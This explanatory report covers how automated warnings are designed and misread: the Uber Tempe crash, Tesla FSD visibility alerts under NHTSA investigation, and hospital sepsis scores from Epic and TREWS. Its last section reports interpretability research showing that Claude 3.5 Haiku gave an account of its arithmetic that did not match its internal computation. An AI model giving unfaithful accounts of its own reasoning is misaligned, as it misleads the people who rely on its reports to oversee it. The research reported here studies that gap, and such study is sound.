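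An attentive driver would probably not have needed a warning. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and react to prevent the crash. This is strong evidence for the board's explanation, even given the software's uncertainty.

The board called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails, but it also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the video. It had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. In autumn 2017 it had also removed the second operator from each car, partly to run more cars. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally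 liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

Uber's design made an attentive driver the main safeguard in an emergency, but the company had good evidence that its drivers were not always attentive. That evidence is the best argument for a warning that could have reached a driver who was looking down.

### Could unstable labels trigger a warning?

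The software had evidence of a problem well before the last 1.2 seconds. A simple alert, triggered when an object's label had changed three times within a few seconds, would have sounded between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

Engineers can write such checks. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which cites the Tempe crash, turns consistent labelling into a formal requirement that a program can test. If a cyclist becomes a pedestrian from one video frame to the next, the system fails. A looser version requires the right label in at least four frames out of five. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) uses related checks to catch errors, for example when a detector draws three boxes around one truck or when the camera and lidar detectors disagree. These checks help engineers find faults, but neither paper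 shows that a driver could use them as an alarm.

A rule that counted every label change would raise false alarms for some harmless objects as they came into view, because labels also change when nothing is wrong. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a lidar tracker that classified 47 of 48 road users correctly, judged by the label each one had for most of its time in view. A reference car had the right label in 99.6% of frames, but another track passed through several labels while the tracker was still estimating the object's size.

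Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the rule had caused one false alarm per trip, there would have been about 50,000 on that route alone. The NTSB does not report how often labels changed in normal driving, so the real number could be far higher or lower. Engineers could reduce false alarms by applying the rule only to objects that stay in view for a second or two and are on the road near the car's planned path. Herzberg would probably still have met those conditions.

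To count label changes, the software has to know that the labels belong to the same object, but Uber's software treated Herzberg as a new object each time her label changed. Engineers would first have had to link those records. The software could then have used her successive positions to detect something moving across the road, whatever its label, and predicted the collision directly. Repairing the prediction is better than warning the driver about this particular fault. A warning is more useful as a backup for faults that nobody has found yet.

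A warning triggered by unstable tracking would not always come early enough. In a later crash, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi's software lost track of her 2.0 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and then identified her only intermittently. Such a warning would have left at most two seconds to react.

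The car itself could also respond to uncertainty. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that Uber's car could probably have slowed down safely while its software resolved the conflict, because there was no other traffic. If it had braked gently, at 2 m/s², from 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached the point of impact almost a second later, at about 24 mph, and would have needed much less room to stop. A false alarm would then cause a short delay rather than an emergency stop, and nobody would have to respond to it. Frequent slowing would still annoy other drivers and could cause rear-end collisions in traffic.

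### What an earlier alert could have changed

From 44 mph, the Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop under full braking, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. To stop before reaching Herzberg, the driver therefore had to be braking fully about 1.1 seconds before impact. An alert at the start of the suppression period would have given her a tenth of a second to react. She might have steered or braked slightly sooner, but she couldn't have stopped in time.

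The Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, according to a Volvo simulation described by the NTSB. Uber had disabled that system during automated driving because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. That night, the driver began braking about 1.7 seconds after looking up. With that reaction time, a warning at 2.5 seconds would have roughly halved the impact speed without preventing the collision. An alert 3.8 seconds before impact could have prevented it, but not if she had taken three seconds to react, as she did to the earlier alert.

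These estimates also assume she would have understood the alert. A warning based on unstable labels could have indicated only that an unidentified object was ahead. She would still have had to look up, find Herzberg in the dark and decide what to do.

Automatic braking does not depend on any of this. In the same simulation, the Volvo's emergency braking activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real result could have been worse. But when a British research group tested a standard XC90 on a closed course, the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

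### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with changes to most of the weaknesses described here:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- Uber removed the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
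- The Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.
- Each car again had two operators. A camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber replayed the crash data through the new software and told the NTSB that the software would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before. Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers had already studied the crash. Uber also reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed the suppression, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. That result does not show whether Uber could have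 removed the suppression safely at the speed of the crash.

The new chime alerted drivers when they had stopped watching the road, but none of the changes the NTSB lists gave them a warning when the software could not consistently identify an object it had detected.

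## Tesla's camera-visibility alerts: when the system does not detect its own degraded state

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance software. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Sun glare, fog and dust can obscure a camera's view, so Tesla also introduced a degradation detection system, meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver.

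On flight 447 and in Tempe, the computers had evidence of a problem, but the people in charge never received it in a usable form. The Tesla crashes raise the possibility that the software had no such evidence because its check for poor camera visibility relied on the same cameras.

Tesla has published little about how its camera-visibility check works. The most detailed public source is *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA asks for the training data, classification threshold and counts of correct and false detections for each of two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that both are trained classifiers that score camera images for signs of an obscured view. If the score is high enough, the driver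 may see an alert that FSD is degraded, or have to take control.

### Nine crashes under investigation

The only fatal crash in the investigation happened near Rimrock, Arizona, in late November 2023. Two vehicles had collided in sun glare on Interstate 17, and Johna Story, 71, got out of another vehicle to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

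The police said the sun had been in the Tesla driver's eyes and did not charge him, according to *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. Carscoops reports that video from the car shows sunlight hiding the road ahead, a car in the next lane slowing down, vehicles parked on the shoulder and a bystander waving. The driver told the police that by the time he saw the stopped cars, he had no room to avoid them.

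NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes in glare, fog or dust. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the NHTSA document that opened the case, describes the alleged problem as the system's failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one fatal and one causing an injury, and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents. It had also redefined the problem, which its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes as a failure to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions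 that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it wrote that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

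Tesla says it has improved the hardware and software and is working with NHTSA. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if that is right, the technique would not solve fog, which scatters light before it reaches the camera.

A year later, Tesla executives told investors that the company had changed its cameras. Transport Topics took this to mean the cameras on older vehicles. MarketBeat reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had mentioned a camera change and noted that NHTSA's filings referred to older vehicles. MarketBeat's version fits better with the rest of the call. In Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Musk described replacing the cameras on cars with an older computer as future work that would require Tesla to set up small factories. He also claimed that the current version of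 FSD was significantly safer than a human driver.

NHTSA's concerns are not findings. An engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). However, the timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which runs to mid-October 2026, lists no defect finding or recall from this investigation. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, and no public version has appeared. Outsiders can also check little of Tesla's earlier analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

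Nine crashes are also weak evidence of how often the system fails. Tesla said in April 2026 that its customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles with FSD. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and NHTSA's documents do not compare FSD with people driving in the same conditions. At Rimrock, glare had already contributed to one collision before the Tesla arrived. The timing of the alerts is stronger evidence, because an alert immediately before a crash is useless however rare the crash is.

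### How early an alert has to come

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for four intervals:

1. from when an obscurity, such as a fog bank, first comes into view to when the system recognises it
2. from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
3. from recognition to any alert
4. from the alert to disengagement

It also asks, for each crash, how long before impact the last visibility alert came. The second and third intervals both start at recognition, so they overlap and should not be added together. For an alert to prevent a collision, the driver needs time to react to it and the car needs room to stop:

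$$t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v}{2a} \le \frac{D}{v}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its deceleration under braking, and $D$ its distance from the obstacle when the first interval begins. The right-hand side is the time until impact if the car does not slow down. The term $v/2a$ is the time the car would take to cover its braking distance at speed $v$.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) in fog, and neither the cameras nor the driver can see beyond 60 metres. A stopped car comes into view two seconds before impact. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², takes 56 metres, which leaves about an eighth of a second for recognition, the alert and the driver's reaction, and no driver can react that fast.

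If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the alert has to come 3.4 seconds before impact, when the stopped car is still 101 metres away and invisible. The system therefore has to warn about the fog before it can detect an obstacle. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic. In Tempe, the safety driver took three seconds to respond to an earlier alert, and with that reaction time the warning would have to come 4.9 seconds before impact.

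The next table uses the same speed and visibility, with a stopped car 150 metres inside a dust cloud. To keep the example simple, the first interval begins when the driver's car enters the cloud. The driver ignores everything except the alert, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard.

| | Quick self-check | Slow self-check |
|---|---|---|
| System recognises the dust | 1.0 s after entry | 3.0 s after entry |
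| Alert sounds | 1.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Driver starts braking | 2.7 s | 4.7 s |
| Distance left | 69 m | 9 m |
| Result | Stops 13 m short | Hits the stopped car at 27 m/s |

In the slow case, the alert sounds 0.2 seconds after the stopped car comes into view. A driver watching the road would do slightly better without it, but would still hit the car at about 26 m/s. The quick case is optimistic because it assumes the driver brakes as hard as possible, and a driver who hears that visibility is poor will probably just ease off.

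NHTSA starts its first interval when the obscurity comes into view, which may be well before the car reaches it. A system that detected a fog bank from 200 metres away would gain almost seven seconds. Glare may start suddenly, for example when a car comes over a hill into low sun.

NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or slows down at or before disengagement. Slowing down then could matter more than a slightly faster alert. With the quick self-check, a driver who takes three seconds to react hits the stopped car at about 23 m/s. If the driver's car slows itself gently, at 3 m/s², from the moment it detects the dust until the driver brakes, it stops 13 metres short. If it instead disengages at the same moment as the alert, the driver must also take over the steering and has less time to do so.

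### When the check fails with the cameras

When the system does not detect that its cameras are degraded, the driver sees the normal display and can easily take it to mean that the cameras are working well. Designers cannot fix this by changing the wording, as they could with a badly worded alert. Even a driver who misunderstands an alert knows that something has happened.

A self-check that uses only the cameras has to assess image quality from the images themselves. Sun glare that turns half the picture white is fairly easy to detect. Thin fog or dust is harder, because the nearby road stays sharp while everything farther away fades to grey. An empty road and a road with a stopped car hidden in the haze can produce almost the same picture.

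Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and its backup. Suppose that in dust the software misses a stopped car one time in ten, and the self-check misses the dust one time in ten. If these failures were independent, they would happen together one time in a hundred, but if the same images cause both, they could happen together one time in ten. A self-check that shares a sensor with the software can still be useful. By Tesla's analysis, better software might have made a difference in three crashes but would have made none in the other six.

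Lowering the self-check's threshold would cause more false alarms, which Tesla has had reason to avoid. Its drivers had complained of "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph with nothing ahead. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), incidents fell after software updates in 2022, and NHTSA later closed a separate investigation into the problem. NHTSA is now asking whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections and braking in poor visibility also made the system miss more real hazards.

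It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away from the screen can miss it and react later, even if the software detected the problem promptly.

At Rimrock, the low sun shone into the driver's eyes as well as the cameras. Drivers often put on sunglasses in such light, and Digital Trends, citing Tesla's owner's manual, reports that the cabin camera's driver monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the eyes. Low sun could therefore impair the road cameras, the driver's view and the main check on the driver's attention at the same time.

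Unlike the cameras, a driver who is dazzled or surrounded by fog knows it, and could slow down without any alert. But they may not do so if they believe the car can see further than they can. Tesla's publicity could encourage this belief. The statements NHTSA asks Tesla to justify include a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's reply to a post saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, that it "can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website does say that FSD requires active supervision.

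NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's ability, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It infers this from the circumstances of the crashes, and no public evidence shows what the drivers believed. The agency has asked Tesla for any research on how well drivers understand FSD's limits in poor visibility.

### Warnings that do not depend on the cameras

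A separate sensor such as radar addresses the common cause directly. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which fog, dust and glare hardly affect, so it could detect the stopped car or show that the cameras had missed something. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues for bringing radar back. It quotes Musk, who said Tesla dropped it because the cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information, and because people drive with their eyes.

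Radar also makes mistakes, such as false readings from reflections, and when sensors disagree, software has to select which reading to use. Many driver-assistance systems ignore radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, so the software might discard a radar detection of a stopped car. Tesla would also have to install radar in cars that don't have it, so a software update wouldn't be enough.

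NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. The title could be read as an admission, but Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that it could also be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case.

A cheaper option would be to base warnings on weather reports. A car with a data connection could receive reports of fog or dust storms and alert the driver well before reaching them. The reports would often be wrong for a particular stretch of road, because fog can fill one valley and leave the next clear, and drivers might learn to ignore the warnings. Glare is easier to predict. The car can calculate the sun's position relative to the car from the time, its location and its heading, without using the cameras. It would still need to know about clouds and hills to avoid warning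 about glare when the sun is hidden.

Tesla could also restrict when people can use FSD, or how fast it drives. This does not require the driver to notice or understand a warning, but the car still has to detect when the restriction applies. If it uses the cameras to do this, the restriction can fail in the same way as the alert. Weather reports and the sun's position would be better triggers, though they would sometimes restrict the car in conditions it could handle.

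Lowering the speed seems safer than disengaging, since a driver who suddenly takes over in fog may see no better than the cameras. With 60 metres of visibility and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at up to about 21 m/s, or 47 mph, can stop in time. Allowing another second for the system to recognise an obstacle and sound an alert reduces this to about 17 m/s, or 38 mph. Engineers would need to know how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare to set such limits for real cars. NHTSA has asked Tesla for those distances.

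## Hospital sepsis alerts: what the risk score measures and what clinicians take it to mean

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and fluids work best when started early, but the early signs, such as a fever and a fast pulse, also appear in many patients who don't have sepsis. Many hospitals therefore run software that monitors electronic patient records and alerts staff when a patient seems at risk.

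Tesla's camera check may fail because it relies on the same images as the driving software. A sepsis alert can similarly be a weak check on clinicians because some of its inputs come from them. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a test, the order raises the patient's score, and the score triggers an alert. The alert looks like a second opinion but partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

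### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It works like this:

1. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the software reads data from the patient's record, including any antibiotics.
2. It multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results. Epic estimated the weights from past patients at three health care organisations.
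3. It converts the total into a score from 0 to 100.
4. If the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, it alerts the staff.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the hospital used 6.

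At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Per 1,000 stays, about 180 patients had an alert, of whom about 23 had sepsis. About 47 others had sepsis but no alert.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which don't record when the illness began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but called its definition of sepsis "imprecise".

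Nurses at Michigan had complained of too many alerts before the study appeared, and the hospital responded by pausing them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients could have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources.

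### Inputs that record what clinicians have done

Doctors order a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, when they suspect sepsis, so the order is evidence of the doctor's opinion as well as the patient's condition. A model trained on past records will therefore learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis. Its prediction may be accurate but useless to the doctor who placed the order.

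Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's performance came from predictions made after clinicians already suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. As a sign of suspicion, they took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then evaluated the same model over three different periods:

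| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, which is roughly the share of all patients who had sepsis. An alert at that stage therefore gave clinicians no information about which patients had it.

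Performance fell most when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture order (0.53) and hardly at all when they counted only scores from before the fluids order (0.61). This fits the idea that the score reflected clinicians' existing suspicion, because they may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis.

However, predicting earlier is also harder because patients have fewer test results and their illness may be less advanced. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On a rough reading, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from predicting earlier, and the rest from losing the clinicians' orders. Leaving out orders reduced performance only slightly before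 patients met the criteria, when the simple model did almost as well as Epic's.

Hospitals other than Michigan had similar problems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's median lead time was zero minutes in two county emergency departments. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when their hospital used the model.

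### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 5% of the patients on a ward have sepsis, or odds of 1 to 19. A doctor examines a patient and finds signs that are six times as common in patients with sepsis as in others. The odds rise to 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. She orders a blood culture, the order raises the risk score above the threshold, and an alert appears.

She may know that the model has tested well. In the first row of the table above, alerts were about 3.7 times as common in stays with sepsis as in stays without it. If she multiplies her odds by 3.7, they become about 22 to 19, and the probability rises to 54%. But the correct calculation has to allow for what she already knew:

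$$\frac{P(S \mid E, A)}{P(\bar{S} \mid E, A)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\bar{S})} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \bar{S})} \times \frac{P(A \mid E, S)}{P(A \mid E, \bar{S})}$$

$S$ means the patient has sepsis, $\bar{S}$ means the patient doesn't, $E$ is what the doctor found, and $A$ is the alert. Suppose the doctor orders a culture for every patient with these signs, and the order alone triggers the alert. Among these patients, the alert is then equally likely with or without sepsis, so the last factor is 1 and the probability stays at 24%. If she used 3.7 instead, she would be counting her examination twice.

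A real score also includes information the clinician may not have seen, such as a new laboratory result, so the correct factor will often be above 1, but she can't work out that factor from the score alone. If the alert listed what had changed since the last score, she could at least see whether the main change was her own order.

The same problem affects a low score. If nobody has suspected sepsis, nobody has ordered the tests that would raise the score. A nurse who finds the low score reassuring is partly relying on her colleagues' lack of suspicion, which she already knew about. An independent warning would be most useful for patients whose sepsis nobody has suspected.

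### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

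A study compared the original and revised sepsis models on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The revised model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. On predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the revised model still scored between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The revised model therefore provides some information that clinicians have not yet acted on, which the original did not do at Michigan.

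Clinicians' actions still affect the new model's measured accuracy. The study used a common definition, Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. It counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The alerts were live at the time, so they may have prompted some of the orders that later made them look correct. The researchers acknowledge this, but found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests the effect was small. The definition also leaves out any patient whose sepsis nobody treated, so the study could not count the cases that both the clinicians and the model missed.

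In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. The new model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. Excluding predictions made after the first order for a culture or antibiotics did not reduce the AUROC, but excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75. That exclusion also raised a separate measure of precision, so it probably changed the mix of patients too, and the model's reliance on clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis may explain only part of the drop. The new model still uses medication data, but Dutta and colleagues do not specify whether this includes antibiotics.

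The same set of encounters included 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 with sepsis, depending on which of three common definitions was used. Clinicians may disagree with all three about timing. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes from eight real cases. On average, they recommended antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert two hours before Sepsis-3 onset would therefore come five hours after the average recommended treatment time, though recommending treatment may be easier in a survey than on a busy ward.

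### What the number means

A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, as Dutta and colleagues point out, though the scale of 0 to 100 makes it look like a percentage. The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A score of 30 would be more than twice the threshold at Michigan but below the one at Emory, so a nurse who moved between the two hospitals would have to relearn what counts as a high score.

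Clinicians can also misunderstand the period an alert covers. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. A doctor who expected sepsis within four hours would nearly always be wrong, and could conclude that the model was useless when it had correctly identified a patient at risk later in the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar contrast for a new model, whose AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers judged it once per patient and 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately.

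Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for a set period, such as eight hours, after each one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that this substantially cut the total, but it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The lack of an alert can be misleading too. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria during that hour, before the model had produced a usable score. Unless the screen marks the score as unavailable, staff could take the lack of an alert to mean that the risk is low. The silence of Flight 447's stall warning was ambiguous in the same way when the aircraft's computers rejected the angle-of-attack data.

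### TREWS: an alert that clinicians could check

The best evidence that a sepsis alert can help comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals who were flagged by the system before they received any antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms), after adjustment for how ill the patients were. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

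Nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may have responded faster when the signs were clearer or the ward was less busy, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the records capture. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study is better evidence for responding quickly than for having the alert. A trial that randomly assigned some wards or hospitals to go without alerts would directly test whether having them helps.

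Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the 31,591 alerts that TREWS produced across the five hospitals in two years, according to Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. For most comparable systems, the figure is between 6% and 45%. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, but they had seen the alert before deciding, so this figure is not a fully independent test of the alerts' accuracy.

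The design probably helped. TREWS asked clinicians to record whether they thought the patient had sepsis, then helped them coordinate treatment. It could show how much each input contributed to the score, though clinicians had little time to look at this. After early feedback from staff, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, so that a doctor could go to the bedside and check.

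A later alert is easier to believe but leaves less time to act. To be useful, an alert has to come when there is evidence to check but before anyone has noticed that evidence. TREWS also learns from clinicians' behaviour, so its alerts could reflect suspicions they already have, as those of Epic's first model did. Adams and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing only alerts that came before antibiotics, but a doctor could still have suspected sepsis and ordered a test before the alert.

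### How clinicians understand the alert

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a community hospital. None fully understood the machine learning behind it. Most could not explain how it differed from the hospital's previous alert, which followed fixed rules, and often attributed the improvement to the number of measurements it used. TREWS combines a patient's history and current condition into a single risk score, but some thought it only checked whether each measurement had crossed a set limit.

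The clinicians didn't see this as a problem. One physician said it was enough to know that the tool used machine learning. They judged TREWS by how it behaved with different patients, by published studies and by what colleagues thought of it. This may be a sensible way to decide how far to trust the tool overall, but it helps less with a single alert. A doctor who believes that TREWS checks each value against a limit could look for one abnormal value, find none and dismiss a correct warning. The interviews don't show how often this happened.

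Doctors and nurses described the system as a "second pair of eyes", which is fair, since it monitors patients while staff are busy elsewhere. Several were relieved that it took over some of that work. But the phrase could also encourage the mistake in the Bayesian example, if clinicians assume that the risk score doesn't already reflect what they wrote down. They were more aware that the software has no access to what they can see at the bedside. Some also worried that colleagues would follow the tool instead of making their own assessments.

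The 20 participants were all at one hospital, and some of the researchers had developed TREWS. The hospital had also involved its staff in the design, so clinicians elsewhere may be less receptive.

### When a prediction misleads nurses

An experiment with nurses tested what happens when a prediction is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe their study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated, from 1 to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. They worked under four conditions:

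- with no AI assistance
- with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- with annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs
- with both the percentage and the annotations

The researchers counted high concern for emergencies and low concern for other patients as good performance. With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI, but with the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse. Participants without AI easily handled some cases that were difficult for the algorithm. When participants saw a misleading prediction for the same cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and non-emergencies for emergencies.

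Morey and colleagues report that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong. They attribute this to the predictions changing how participants thought about the patients, rather than to lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Showing the relevant data next to a score may therefore not be enough for people to notice that the score is wrong.

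The figures describe the extremes, so they don't show whether the tool would help or harm on average. That depends on how often its predictions mislead people. Nearly all the participants were students, and they worked from records of past patients. A nurse on a ward can examine the patient, as the clinicians who used TREWS preferred to do. But if she sees someone else first because of a misleadingly low score, she may not examine the patient in time.

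## Language models: stated reasons and confidence compared with internal computation

When researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, it answered 95. They then asked how it had got that. The reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the researchers had also traced the calculation inside the model, and it worked differently. As Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe it, two paths ran in parallel:

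1. One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concluded that the sum was near 92.
2. The other path found the last digit. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a number ending in 5.
3. The two results together gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

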